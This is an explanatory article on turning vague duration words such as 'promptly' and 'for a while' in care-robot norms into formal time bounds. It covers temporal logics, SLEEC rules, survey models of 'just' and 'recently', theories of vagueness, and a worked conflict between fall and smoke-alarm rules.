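# Vague time words in robot norms: how "promptly" becomes a time bound

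## What must a robot be told before it can act "promptly"?

A norm is a rule, shared in a community, about what people should or should not do. Many norms involve a duration but give no number, such as "call for help promptly," "do not interrupt her for a while," or "come back soon." People follow these norms and seldom ask how many minutes they allow. Some researchers who work on robots for homes and hospitals want the robots to follow them too, and write them in temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about what happens over time. A planning program can then search for actions that make a statement true, and a checking program can test a recording of the robot against it. Neither program can use "promptly" until somebody replaces the word with something definite.

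Suppose a care robot patrolling a nursing home at night finds a person lying on the floor, and a norm requires it to call for help promptly. This norm has a trigger, the event that brings it into force (finding the person), a response (calling for help), and a duration, which limits the time between them. Trigger and response are established terms, and *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2011) uses them for the two halves of any rule of the form "whenever p, eventually q". Sensors can register that someone is on the floor, and the telephone system can register that a call went out, but nothing registers whether the call was prompt. For that, the robot needs a time bound, a number that limits how long the response may take, which people leave out when they state the norm.

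### Why write the norm down at all

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) argue in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that imitation is not enough, even though a robot trained to imitate good nurses might call quickly without being told how quickly. They define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. Queuing for coffee is a norm, while taking milk in it is only a common preference, because nobody demands that others do the same. A system that has learned only to reproduce what people do, or to avoid what they punish, cannot tell these cases apart. Such systems, Malle and colleagues write, "cannot express what they have learned", and they cannot recognise a conflict between two norms because they hold no norms to compare. If the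 daughter of the woman who fell asks why the robot took so long, or why it left another resident alone in order to call, a useful answer has to cite a rule.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, similarly want a robot's norms to depend on context, and want the robot to be able to communicate its norms and learn them, if possible from a single spoken instruction. They chose temporal logic to meet these requirements. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, built a simulated shopping robot that can discuss its rules in English. When a user tells it "you must not leave the store", it adds the rule to its list and, if asked which rules it broke, answers that it has already left. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes a program that accepts exceptions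 to norms during a conversation. The program answered all 1,536 test cases correctly, but it was compared only with guessing among five possible answers.

Stating a norm explicitly reveals that its time bound is missing. Malle and colleagues warn that an instruction always leaves both the context and the action underspecified, so a robot that knows "if someone falls, call" must still select the specific form of the action. That includes how soon to call. Malle and colleagues also place norms on a scale of demand, from "it is suggested" to "it is required", but even a required action can have a vague time limit.

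### "Always" and "eventually"

Pnueli (1977) proposed temporal logic for reasoning about computer programs. He wanted to express invariance, where a property holds throughout a program's execution, and eventuality, where one situation sooner or later follows another. Kasenberg and Scheutz use a version called linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds four operators to propositional logic. Kasenberg (2018) explains them in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*. X φ means that φ holds in the next time step. G φ ("always") means that φ holds now and at all future steps. F φ ("eventually") means that φ holds at some present or future step. φ U ψ means that φ holds until ψ does.

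Without its adverb, the care robot's norm looks like this:

G(fall → F call)

Suppose the norm is written in temporal logic as "always, if the robot finds a person on the floor, then eventually it calls." A call one second later makes the formula true, and so does a call next year. The formula is false only if the robot finds someone and never calls. No finite recording can show a breach, because the robot might still call after the recording ends. Leslie Lamport, recalling the seminar of about 1978 that led to his paper *‘Sometime’ is Sometimes ‘Not Never’*, remarks that in Pnueli's logic "always" and "eventually" mean what they mean to ordinary people. The norm, however, requires the robot to call "promptly". A guarantee that something will eventually happen can be worth proving about a program, since it holds on slow and fast machines alike, but it is very little help to a person on the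 floor.

The norms in the robot papers are of this timeless kind. Kasenberg and Scheutz give a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot four norms, weighted by importance: keep all rooms clean (1), do not be damaged (200), do not injure humans or allow them to be injured (40,000), and do not talk to humans while they are speaking (5). None of them includes a time bound. The dialogue system of Kasenberg and colleagues accepts English norms with one "always" or one "eventually" but not both, so a user could not state G(fall → F call) to it, although its planner accepts a wider range of formulas.

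In one scenario, the weights make a time bound unnecessary. Kasenberg and Scheutz's robot incurs a penalty for every time step in which it suspends a norm. It finds broken glass in a room that the human enters with probability 0.125 at each step. Ignoring the glass for a single step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, while vacuuming it up, which damages the robot, carries a penalty of 200. The robot therefore vacuums at once, although no norm contains the word "promptly". To apply this method to the fall, a designer would have to supply the probability of harm for each further minute on the floor, which is probably harder to obtain than a deadline. And if the designer writes the norm as G(fall → F call), delay carries no penalty, because a late call still satisfies the norm and so there is no time step to penalize.

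The X operator can set a limit in LTL by listing each allowed step, so that the robot must call now, in the next step, or in the one after that. Somebody still has to decide how many steps to allow and how long a step lasts.

### Putting in the number

Signal temporal logic (STL) makes the limit part of the language. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced it for statements about signals, that is, quantities that vary over time, such as a heart rate or the distance to a wall. Formulas in STL contain numerical thresholds for the signals and explicit time intervals for the operators. The care robot's norm becomes

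G(fall → F[0,τ] call)

where τ, the Greek letter tau, is the time bound. Always, if the robot finds a person on the floor, it calls at some moment between 0 and τ later. Engineers state many requirements in this shape. *DeepSTL* (2021), a system for translating English requirements into STL, has the example that whenever one signal is above 5, there must be a point within the next 10 time units at which another signal is below 2.

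*Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control* (Ahmad, 2026) defines when such formulas are true. F[a,b] φ holds at a time t if φ holds at some moment between t + a and t + b. G[a,b] φ holds at t if φ holds at every moment in that window. To judge a recorded night, a checking program searches for a call within τ of each moment at which the robot found somebody. The formula is false for the whole night if any discovery has no call in its window, and it is true if nobody fell that night.

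Suppose the robot finds the woman at 2:14:00 and calls at 2:15:10. This 70-second delay satisfies the norm if τ is 90 seconds but violates it if τ is 60 seconds. When τ is 90 seconds, a call at exactly 90 seconds still counts, because *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (2026) defines the windows to include their end points, but a call a tenth of a second later does not. A time bound with this kind of sharp cutoff is a fixed deadline.

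The recording must continue past the last discovery, or the checking program cannot finish. Ahmad calls the minimum time needed to evaluate a formula its time horizon. The lengths of nested windows add up, so for an eight-hour shift and a τ of two minutes, the recording must cover eight hours and two minutes. The word *fall* must also stand for the moment of discovery. If it stayed true for as long as the woman lay there, every instant would start a new time limit, and the robot would have to keep calling, at intervals of no more than τ, until somebody helped her up. In a later article on checking simulations against STL, Maler and Ničković tie their requirement to the moment a trigger signal rises, and the same approach works here.

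STL also keeps the unbounded operators. *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), which applies the logic to robot missions, defines them as the bounded operators with the window [0,∞). The LTL version of the norm is therefore the STL version with τ set to infinity, and a designer who leaves the number out has in effect chosen the most lenient bound possible. The logic also doesn't prevent a bad choice of τ, since three hours is as well-formed as thirty seconds. Ahmad makes the general point that a formal specification lets a person read what the robot is supposed to do but cannot guarantee that it captures what people intended in every situation.

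### "For a while"

Some norms need a minimum duration. Suppose the woman is back in bed and a nurse tells the robot to leave her in peace for a while. From the moment of the request, the norm is

G[0,τ] ¬interrupt

with ¬ for "not": at every moment from now until τ has passed, the robot does not interrupt her. Here a larger τ makes the norm harder to keep, whereas in the calling norm a larger τ makes it easier. A missing number therefore does opposite kinds of damage. With τ at infinity in the calling norm, the robot may delay the call as long as it likes, provided that it calls in the end. With τ at infinity in the nurse's norm, it must never interrupt the woman again.

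A single requirement can contain both a deadline and a minimum duration. In Maler and Ničković's example, a signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units of the trigger and then stay there for at least 300. "Come back soon and sit with her for a while" has the same structure, but with "soon" and "a while" in place of the numbers.

Sometimes a norm can refer to an event instead of a time bound. Kasenberg and Scheutz write the norm against talking to people who are speaking as an "until": the robot does not talk until the person has stopped. If the nurse meant "leave her in peace until she wakes", the robot needs a way to detect waking but no τ. This works less well for the fall. "Do nothing else until you have called" puts the call before the robot's other actions, but a robot that stood motionless beside the woman for an hour before calling would still have complied.

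### Why the number is missing

A speaker may say "promptly" instead of giving a time limit that already exists. For example, the nursing home might have a written fall protocol that gives staff two minutes to respond, and the nurse instructing the robot might say "promptly" because all her colleagues know the protocol. The time limit can then be found by checking the protocol or asking her.

"Promptly" may also be context-dependent, meaning that it applies to different durations in different situations. It allows less time for helping a woman who is bleeding and does not answer than for helping one who sits up and asks for a hand, and a prompt reply to a letter may take days. Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms mentioned belonged to only one scene. They describe this as initial research, and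 it did not examine time limits, but if norms vary this much between scenes, their time limits probably do too. The robot then needs a separate τ for each kind of situation and a way to recognise which kind it is in. Malle and colleagues list the place, the time of day, the people present and the robot's own role among the things that make up a context.

A number may also be missing because the word "promptly" has no sharp boundary. For the same woman with the same injury in the same corridor, a call after ten seconds is prompt and a call after an hour is not, but for some delays in between, a competent English speaker cannot say whether the word applies. A word with such borderline cases is vague, whichever philosophical account of vagueness is correct. Searching protocols for a number will not settle these cases. Either somebody must choose a cutoff, or the formal language must work without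 one.

"Promptly" is context-dependent and vague, and in a care home with a protocol it also omits the duration. This makes it easy to apply the wrong remedy. For example, a nurse who never had a number in mind will make one up if pressed, and a single time bound computed from all kinds of falls may suit none of them.

Engineers and researchers have supplied the bound in four ways. Designers can pick a number and write it into the rule, for instance in SLEEC, a small formal language with time limits for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules. With parametric signal temporal logic, they leave the bound τ open in the formula, and a program works out which values fit recorded examples of behaviour. Fuzzy temporal semantics gives a timed statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, so a call can become gradually less prompt as seconds pass. In elicitation, researchers ask people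 how long is too long and use the answers to build a bound or a curve of satisfaction against time.

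## What do people mean by "soon", "just" and "recently"?

"John has just smoked a cigarette" suggests that a few minutes have passed, while "John has just married" suggests days or weeks. *Implicit Quantification of Temporal Adverbials* (van Jaarsveld and Schreuder, 1985) uses a similar pair of sentences. Words such as "soon", "recent" and "just" set no clear limit on the gap between the moment of speech and the event, but the rest of the sentence narrows the range. In two experiments that varied how often people perform an act and how long it takes, participants gave larger numerical estimates of the gap for rarer and longer acts. "Just" therefore covers a short time after smoking a cigarette, which takes minutes and which a smoker does many times a day, but a much longer time after a wedding, since few people marry more than once or twice.

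### Ratings of four time words

*A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) expresses this observation as a formula. Temporal adverbials are words or phrases that place an event in time. The data come from an online survey that Kenneweg and four co-workers published in 2024. Adult native English speakers read a line such as "Tom's Birthday was 1 day ago", then the statement "Tom had his birthday recently", and marked on a scale how well the statement applied.

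The survey covered six events: brushing one's teeth, a birthday, a vacation, a sabbatical, a year abroad and getting married. It tested four adverbials ("just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago") at seven elapsed times for each event. Each event had its own questionnaire, which 100 people completed. This produced 6 × 4 × 7 × 100 = 16,800 ratings, which Kenneweg and colleagues rescaled to between 0 and 1. All four adverbials refer to the past, so the data don't cover "soon".

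The model calculates a rating in two steps. The first step uses only the event and the elapsed time t:

P_Ev(t) = ½ (erf(t / (√2 σ_e)) + 1)

Here erf is the error function, a standard S-shaped curve. P_Ev is 0.5 when no time has passed and climbs towards 1 as t grows. Each event has its own σ_e, which determines how slowly P_Ev climbs. Kenneweg and colleagues interpret P_Ev as the probability that people would describe the event as having happened before now. A few milliseconds after somebody puts down the toothbrush, it is not quite clear that the brushing is in the past, but after a few minutes it is.

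The second step takes this value, x, and uses only the adverbial:

P_Adv(x) = exp(−½ ((x − μ_a) / σ_a)²)

This is a bell curve that peaks at μ_a with a height of 1 and has a width of σ_a. "Just" peaks at 0.48 and has a width of 0.04. "Recently" peaks at 0.45 and is about twice as wide, at 0.09, so it applies for longer. "Some time ago" peaks at 0.78 and "long time ago" at 1.00.

Suppose somebody brushed her teeth an hour ago. The σ_e for brushing teeth is 935 minutes, so t/σ_e is 60/935, or 0.064, and the first step gives 0.526. That is 0.046, or 1.14 widths, above the peak of "just". The second step therefore gives 0.52, which means "I just brushed my teeth" is about half applicable. After a day (1,440 minutes), the first step gives 0.938 and "just" scores practically zero. For getting married, σ_e is 2,334,869 minutes, so a day after the wedding the first step gives 0.5002 and "just" scores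 0.88.

The scores for the hour after brushing and the day after the wedding are approximate because Kenneweg and colleagues give the peaks and widths to only two decimal places. Rounding alone could put the first score between about 0.35 and 0.67 and the second between about 0.77 and 0.94. The score for a day after brushing is practically zero regardless of rounding.

### The event sets the scale

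In the first step, σ_e appears only as the divisor of t, so changing the event only stretches or shrinks the time axis. The curve for "just" after a wedding has the same shape as the curve for "just" after brushing one's teeth, but it is about 2,500 times as long. The table shows when each word's score falls to 0.5, calculated from the published parameters and subject to the same rounding.

| Event | σ_e | "Just" falls to 0.5 after | "Recently" falls to 0.5 after |
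|---|---|---|---|
| Brushing teeth | 15.6 hours | 64 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Birthday | 219 days | 15 days | 31 days |
| Vacation | 275 days | 19 days | 39 days |
| Sabbatical | 555 days | 38 days | 78 days |
| Year abroad | 862 days | 59 days | 121 days |
| Getting married | 1,621 days | 110 days | 228 days |

Kenneweg and colleagues compared this model with a simpler one that uses a separate bell curve for every pair of event and adverbial. The simpler model needs 24 curves with 48 adjustable numbers, while the two-step model needs ten curves (six for events and four for adverbials) with 14 adjustable numbers. The average gap between a model's prediction and an individual rating was 0.20 for both. The two-step model did slightly better on brushing teeth (0.19 against 0.22) and slightly worse on getting married (0.19 against 0.18). With 16 events and 16 adverbials, the simpler model would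 need 256 curves and the two-step model would need 32.

Some of the average error of 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1, comes from disagreement between raters, which no single curve can remove. A more serious weakness is that Kenneweg and colleagues measured the error on the same ratings they used to fit the curves. The result therefore shows that the model can summarise ratings for these six events, but not that it can predict ratings for a new one. They acknowledge that a new event would need new survey data. The model also gives odd scores for very recent events. Because its first step never gives less than 0.5, "some time ago" scores 0.34 for something that happened this instant, and "just", on the published figures, never scores above 0.88. "Some time ago" also has the largest average error of the four adverbials, at 0.28.

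The σ_e values agree with van Jaarsveld and Schreuder's finding. A birthday and a wedding each last about a day, but birthdays come every year, and σ_e is about seven times as large for getting married as for a birthday. Kenneweg and colleagues think frequency and duration probably determine σ_e, but did not test this.

Eggert (2026), in *PAA*, who also worked on the survey and the model, applies the same idea of scale to phrases such as "shortly before" and "long before". He starts from Allen's interval algebra, a set of thirteen relations between two stretches of time, such as "before", "meets" and "overlaps". In one of his examples, shifting an interval by only 0.4 units changes the relation from "before" to "meets" to "overlaps". He replaces the exact start and end points with probability distributions, so that each relation gets a probability that changes smoothly. If every length and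 uncertainty grows by the same factor, the probabilities stay the same, so one month before a two-month interval can be as clearly "before" as one hour before a two-hour interval.

This kind of uncertainty is the smaller problem for the care robot. Its log records, to the second, when the discovery and the call happened. The doubt is whether the 70 seconds between them count as prompt.

A designer cannot take the scale for "promptly" from frequency and duration either. If rare events stretched "promptly" as they stretch "just", the robot would be allowed more time to call for help when a resident falls for the first time than when a resident who falls every week falls again. The time allowed after a fall is short because delay can cause harm, and neither the survey nor the Nijmegen experiments varied harm.

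### One more second

Suppose everyone agrees that a call ten seconds after the robot finds the woman is prompt. One more second cannot turn a prompt call into a late one, so calls after eleven and twelve seconds are prompt too. After 3,590 such steps, we reach the conclusion that a call after an hour is prompt. This is the sorites paradox, and it arises for any vague word. Kenneweg and colleagues give a version for height, in which steps of one millimetre lead from a tall person of 2.5 metres to a "tall" person of ten millimetres.

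Fernando, in *Temporal propositions as vague predicates*, discusses the paradox for statements about time and builds on an answer by the philosopher Haim Gaifman. The paradox arises from a principle of tolerance: if a word applies to one case, it also applies to any case near enough. Gaifman proposes that people always apply such a word within some finite set of cases they are comparing. He calls a set feasible if it does not contain a complete chain of small steps from a case where the word applies to a case where it does not. Tolerance leads to no contradiction in a feasible set. If the set does contain such a chain, the word is no longer tolerant and has a sharp cutoff somewhere.

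A nurse who reviews three nights might find delays of 20 seconds, 40 seconds and 25 minutes. She can call the first two prompt and the third late without deciding where "prompt" ends, because her set has no delays between 40 seconds and 25 minutes. A formula with a time bound τ must classify every possible delay in advance, including a whole chain of closely spaced delays from ten seconds to an hour. Gaifman says that sets containing a whole chain do not arise in practice, but they arguably do when someone writes a specification for a robot, and on his own account the word then needs a sharp cutoff.

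### Three accounts of a vague word

Kenneweg and colleagues also summarise three better-known accounts of vagueness, and τ stands for something different in each. To compare them, suppose that for the woman on the floor, a call within 60 seconds is clearly prompt, a call after more than 180 seconds is clearly not, and anything in between is borderline.

According to Timothy Williamson's epistemic theory, "prompt" has a sharp edge that nobody knows. One particular second is the last prompt one, and the sorites argument fails at that step. Somebody who thinks the edge is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 180 seconds should be 95% confident that a call after 66 seconds is prompt, and 50% confident that a call after 120 seconds is. On this view a fixed deadline is appropriate, but the correct one is hard to find, which favours learning it from examples. If the staff accepted a delay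 of 70 seconds and complained about one of 170 in the same circumstances, the edge lies between the two, and more examples would narrow the range. A designer who picks a number can be wrong, so a cautious one would have the robot aim well below her best estimate.

In Kit Fine's supervaluationism (1975), any cutoff that respects the clear cases of a vague word is admissible. A statement is supertrue if it is true on every admissible cutoff and superfalse if it is false on every one. "The call was prompt" is supertrue after 40 seconds, superfalse after 300 seconds, and neither after 100 seconds. Each admissible cutoff breaks the sorites chain, but they break it in different places, so there is no one step at which everybody must stop. There is then no correct τ within the borderline range, and a designer can legitimately choose 90 seconds for simplicity. A call after 100 seconds would break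 her rule without clearly breaking the norm, and a checking program could report this with a third verdict, "undetermined", alongside "kept" and "broken". Kenneweg and colleagues object that supervaluationism does not explain where the boundaries lie or how speakers decide in a particular context, so somebody would still have to ask people where the borderline range begins and ends.

Fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, replaces a set's sharp boundary with degrees of membership. Someone might belong to the set of tall people to degree 0.8. If the degree of promptness falls evenly from 1 at 60 seconds to 0 at 180 seconds, a call after 100 seconds is prompt to degree 0.67. Each step of the sorites argument is then almost true, since one more second lowers the degree by only 1/120, but 120 steps lower it from 1 to 0. This account supports using fuzzy temporal semantics and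 curves of satisfaction against time. If the nursing home wants an alarm whenever the robot breaks the norm, somebody still has to choose a cutoff degree below which the alarm sounds.

Kenneweg and colleagues do not discuss norms, and these matches between accounts and methods are inferences from what each account claims. The matches are also loose. Someone who accepts Williamson's sharp edge might still give the robot a gradual penalty, because the harm to the woman grows gradually whatever "prompt" means. Someone who believes in degrees might still want a fixed deadline because staff can remember it.

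### Why the ratings do not settle the matter

Kenneweg and colleagues adopt Williamson's account without testing it against the others, and their formula would fit equally well under any of the three. The 0.52 for "just" an hour after brushing one's teeth could be the probability that an hour falls within a sharp but unknown boundary, the share of admissible boundaries that include an hour, or the degree to which "I just brushed my teeth" is true.

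*TRAVELER* (2025), a benchmark for temporal reasoning that draws on the same survey, first describes the participants as rating "the degree to which" an adverbial could be applied, then describes the results as the probability that a speaker would use it. These are different quantities, and a mark on a scale doesn't show which one a participant meant. A scale also invites graded answers. A participant who believed that "just" has an exact cutoff, but was unsure where, would probably mark the middle, and so would one who thought the statement was half true.

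A mean rating of 0.5 can come from 100 people who all mark the middle of the scale, or from 50 who mark the top and 50 who mark the bottom. In the first case everyone finds the statement borderline, while in the second people have clear opinions but disagree. A designer would want to know which was true of "promptly", because she could settle a disagreement by choosing whose standard the robot should follow, but that choice would not make the word less vague.

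### From describing the past to judging conduct

The survey words describe when something happened, so a person who says "I just brushed my teeth" after five hours has chosen an odd word but done nothing wrong. People use "promptly" in a norm to judge what somebody did, and whether a call was prompt therefore depends partly on what the caller could have done. If the robot's connection failed for two minutes while it kept trying to call, many people would excuse the delay, but they would condemn it if the robot had spent those two minutes vacuuming. The delay is the same length in both cases, so a curve over elapsed time cannot distinguish them.

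American courts judge whether something was done "promptly" by what is reasonable in the circumstances. Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, collects rulings in Adams Drafting's *“Promptly” and “Immediately”*. In one of them, a New York appeals court held in 2006 that prompt notice under an insurance policy means notice "within a reasonable time in view of all of the facts and circumstances". Adams finds that courts apply the same standard to "immediately", although many people assume that word demands faster action. The law firm Duane Morris describes a Delaware judge's ruling that notice given after ten months may in some circumstances be prompt.

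Judges can apply this standard because they look back at a single case with the facts in front of them, but a robot has to act before anybody has judged the circumstances. Contract drafters have a similar problem, because the parties want to know in advance what they must do. Where the parties need something stricter, Adams recommends adding a limit, as in "promptly, but in no event later than X days". According to Oregon REALTORS's *What's Next*, standard forms in Oregon define "promptly" as "as soon as practicable, but no more than 2 business days". These clauses keep the vague standard and add a fixed deadline. Somebody who could have given notice within an hour but waits until the second afternoon has met the deadline but may still have broken the clause. The STL formula G(fall → F[0,τ] call) contains only the deadline, so a robot that could call immediately but waits until just before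 τ fully satisfies it.

Regulators also use "promptly" without setting a time, as in the American rules that require institutions to report serious problems in research with human subjects. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP, 2022) advises that prompt reporting may mean within days for a more serious incident, while a few weeks may be enough for a less serious one. The time allowed depends on how serious the incident is, as it should for a fall. OHRP also accepts a short initial report, followed by a fuller one once the institution has investigated. A care robot could likewise call at once to say that a resident is on the floor and add later whether she is awake or bleeding. This would make a short τ easier to meet, since the robot would not have to assess her before calling.

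These documents show how lawyers and officials interpret "promptly", but not what nurses, residents or families mean by it. A short search found no direct studies of how people understand "promptly", "soon" or "immediately" in instructions or rules. *Robot Tasks with Fuzzy Time Requirements from Natural Language Instructions* (2024) comes close, since its participants drew curves of their satisfaction over time, but most of its instructions already specified a time, such as ten minutes.

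*Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023) is the closest study of wording. It examines how people interpret trigger-action rules ("when this happens, do that"), which are common in home automation. Several participants took "as soon as" to mean an exact instant. One wanted the action to happen when "the first ray of sunshine enters the room", and another linked the phrase to things that must be done "immediately, promptly". The study is qualitative and concerns when a rule should take effect. In the fall norm, "as soon as you find someone on the floor" would set when the time limit starts. The participants' remarks do not show how many seconds they would have accepted after that.

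## What happens when designers pick the number themselves?

A designer who has no evidence about how many seconds people would accept can still choose a figure and write it into the rule. Researchers at York, Toronto and Montréal do this in the rule language SLEEC. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply it to ALMI, a prototype home robot. ALMI helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook a pasta dish, and it calls emergency support after a fall or a fire. Their three sample rules all contain a number of minutes:

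- At mealtime, the robot informs the user within 10 minutes. If the user is occupied, it reminds them later.
- When the smoke detector sounds, the robot calls emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When the robot finds a person on the floor, it calls emergency support within 4 minutes. If the person does not assent, it must not call for 4 minutes.

Apart from the clause about assent, the fall rule is the nursing-home norm with τ set to 4 minutes. A robot that finds the woman at 2:14:00 may call as late as 2:18:00, so the call at 2:15:10 meets the rule with 2 minutes 50 seconds to spare.

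### The parts of a rule

In SLEEC notation, the smoke rule is written as "when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes". *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) defines the grammar and the exact meaning of each form. A rule has a trigger and a response, which is an event that must or must not happen. "Within" introduces a time limit. An "unless" clause, called a defeater, cancels or replaces the response when a condition holds. The condition refers to measures, which are facts the robot can look up at any time, such as the room temperature or whether the user assents. An "otherwise" clause gives a fallback if the response doesn't happen in time. In one example, a firefighting drone that cannot sound its alarm within 2 seconds flies home.

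Defeaters let a designer set different time limits for different situations. Yaman and colleagues give a dressing robot 2 minutes to finish dressing its user, 90 seconds if the room is below 19 degrees, and 60 seconds if it is below 17. A designer could likewise set a shorter limit for a fall when the woman is bleeding. ALMI's fall rule has the same limit for every fall in which calling is allowed.

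A ban must have a time limit, because without one it would disable the action permanently. A rule that requires a response can omit the limit, but the researchers' two main checking tools then interpret the rule in opposite ways. Yaman and colleagues' definitions let the robot respond after any delay, as with "eventually" in LTL. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) treats an omitted limit as zero, so the robot must respond at once.

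*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) gives an example of a robot that normally has 2 minutes to call after a fall. Above a certain emergency level, the rule requires the call but sets no time limit. The rule's writers probably meant "immediately", but the tool relies on the translation that Yaman and colleagues use, so the robot has unlimited time to call after the most serious falls.

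### From a principle to a rule

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a group of users, carers, ethicists, lawyers and engineers can write such rules. The group first lists the principles that matter in the setting, such as autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm. For each principle it picks a proxy, something more concrete that the robot can act on. For example, assent is a proxy for autonomy, and the robot can register it through voice recognition. The group then compares the proxies with the robot's capabilities to produce preliminary rules, such as opening the curtains whenever the user asks.

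The group then looks for ways the rule could cause harm. The user may be undressed, so the group adds a defeater that has the robot keep the curtains closed in that case and explain why. The group checks the longer rule in the same way. Refusing might badly upset the user, so a second defeater has the robot open the curtains if the user is highly distressed. The group stops when further refinement would add nothing relevant.

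None of the example rules in Townsend and colleagues contains a duration. Their method includes a guided conversation in which stakeholders discuss the scope of a principle, its essence, what it protects, and how the robot could put it into practice. None of the questions is about how soon the robot should act or how long it should hold back. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses the same process and describes the resulting rules as consistent and conflict-free, but rules can be both and still have time limits that suit nobody.

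### Where the minutes come from

Calinescu and colleagues give no source for the 10, 2 or 4 minutes. The ALMI project chose the robot's two tasks together with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona, but the paper does not mention asking them about time limits. Kleijwegt and colleagues do not explain their limit either. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) also do not explain theirs in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, which presents a tool for writing and checking SLEEC rules. Feng and colleagues say in their introduction that a dressing robot can protect its user's privacy by "promptly completing the dressing task". Their example rule for the same robot limits when dressing starts rather than when it ends, requiring it to start within 10 minutes of a request. They do not explain the 10 minutes.

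The figures also differ between papers with overlapping authors. After a fall, the limit for calling is 4 minutes for ALMI and 2 minutes in the example by Kleijwegt and colleagues, while the dressing robot's fall rule has no limit. After a smoke alarm, ALMI has 2 minutes to call, while the assistive robot in Kolyakov and colleagues has 300 seconds (5 minutes). The authors probably chose these numbers to illustrate the language, not as recommendations, but a reader could easily copy them into a real robot.

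Yaman and colleagues come closest to explaining where a number should come from. They let a designer name a time limit as a constant and leave its value open until deployment, when it can reflect the hardware, the environment or the user's preferences. The drone's alarm deadline is one such constant, which they set to 3 time units to run their checks. In one rule, they require the drone to warn a bystander within 2 seconds of starting to film, because a later warning might come after the drone has already violated the person's privacy. This reason supports a short limit, but it would support one second or three seconds equally well.

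### A fall and a smoke alarm

Once the rules contain numbers, a program can check whether the robot can obey them all. Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into tock-CSP, a formal notation for interacting processes in which an event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. The program FDR then explores the situations that can arise when two rules apply together. The rules conflict if the robot can get into a situation where no action, including waiting, obeys both.

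Calinescu and colleagues report such a conflict between ALMI's fall rule and its smoke rule. Suppose the woman falls and refuses help, which bans the robot from calling for p minutes. The smoke detector sounds s minutes after the fall, and the smoke rule requires a call within d minutes of the alarm. The robot must therefore call by s + d but may not call before p. It can keep both rules by waiting until the ban ends, provided that the ban ends in time. It cannot keep both when

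s + d < p

With p = 4 and d = 2, the two rules conflict whenever the alarm sounds less than 2 minutes after the fall. If the woman refuses help at 2:14 and the detector sounds at 2:15, the call is due by 2:17 but forbidden until 2:18. If the detector sounds at 2:16:30, the robot can follow both rules by calling between 2:18:00 and 2:18:30, but a possible fire then goes unreported for at least 90 seconds because of a refusal that had nothing to do with fire.

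The paper gives the length of the ban as 4 minutes in its table of rules but 3 minutes in its prose. The prose also describes the conflict as possible at any time in the three minutes after the fall. With a 3-minute ban, however, only an alarm in the first minute makes it impossible to keep both rules. If the alarm comes later, the robot can keep both by waiting.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to 1 minute. The inequality then becomes s + 2 < 1, which no alarm after the fall can satisfy. A ban of 2 minutes would also have worked, and they do not say why they prefer 1. The ban was there to respect the woman's decision, but the rules now permit the robot to call against her wishes after a single minute. The deadline for reporting a fire now determines the length of the ban, which ought to depend on how long the robot should respect a refusal.

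### The same conflict in reverse

The shorter ban doesn't help if the smoke alarm comes first. Suppose the detector sounds at 2:14:00. The robot has until 2:16:00 to call, and it puts off the call to finish something else. At 2:15:30 it finds the woman on the floor, conscious and refusing help. The ban now prevents it from calling until 2:16:30, 30 seconds after the smoke call is due.

In general, if the fall happens f minutes after the alarm and the robot has not yet called, it cannot keep both rules when f + p > d. A shorter ban makes this conflict less likely, but with any ban, a fall close enough to the deadline will still cause it. The table applies both inequalities to a smoke limit of 2 minutes and assumes that the robot may call at the moment the ban ends.

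| Length of ban | Fall first: the robot cannot answer an alarm in time if it sounds | Alarm first: a robot that has not yet called is stuck if the fall happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | less than 2 minutes after the fall | at any time before the call is due |
| 3 minutes | less than 1 minute after the fall | at any time before the call is due |
| 2 minutes | never | at any time after the alarm |
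| 1 minute | never | more than 1 minute after the alarm |
| 30 seconds | never | more than 90 seconds after the alarm |

Yaman and colleagues count this pattern as a conflict. One of their rules requires the firefighting drone to go home within 1 minute of a low-battery warning, and another bars it from going home for 5 minutes after it sounds its alarm. FDR finds a case in which the alarm sounds 13 seconds after the battery warning. The one-minute deadline arrives 47 seconds later, while the drone is still barred from going home. By the same definition, ALMI's revised fall and smoke rules still conflict.

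A robot that calls as soon as the smoke detector sounds avoids this problem, but the smoke rule does not require an immediate call.

Designers can also resolve the conflict without changing the numbers. Calinescu and colleagues describe guardrails, which are checks that run alongside the robot's own software and block forbidden actions. The smoke rule has higher priority, so their guardrail for the fall rule stops applying when a smoke alarm is active, whichever event comes first. With that priority, the original 4-minute ban would not have blocked the smoke call, so there was no need to shorten it for that reason.

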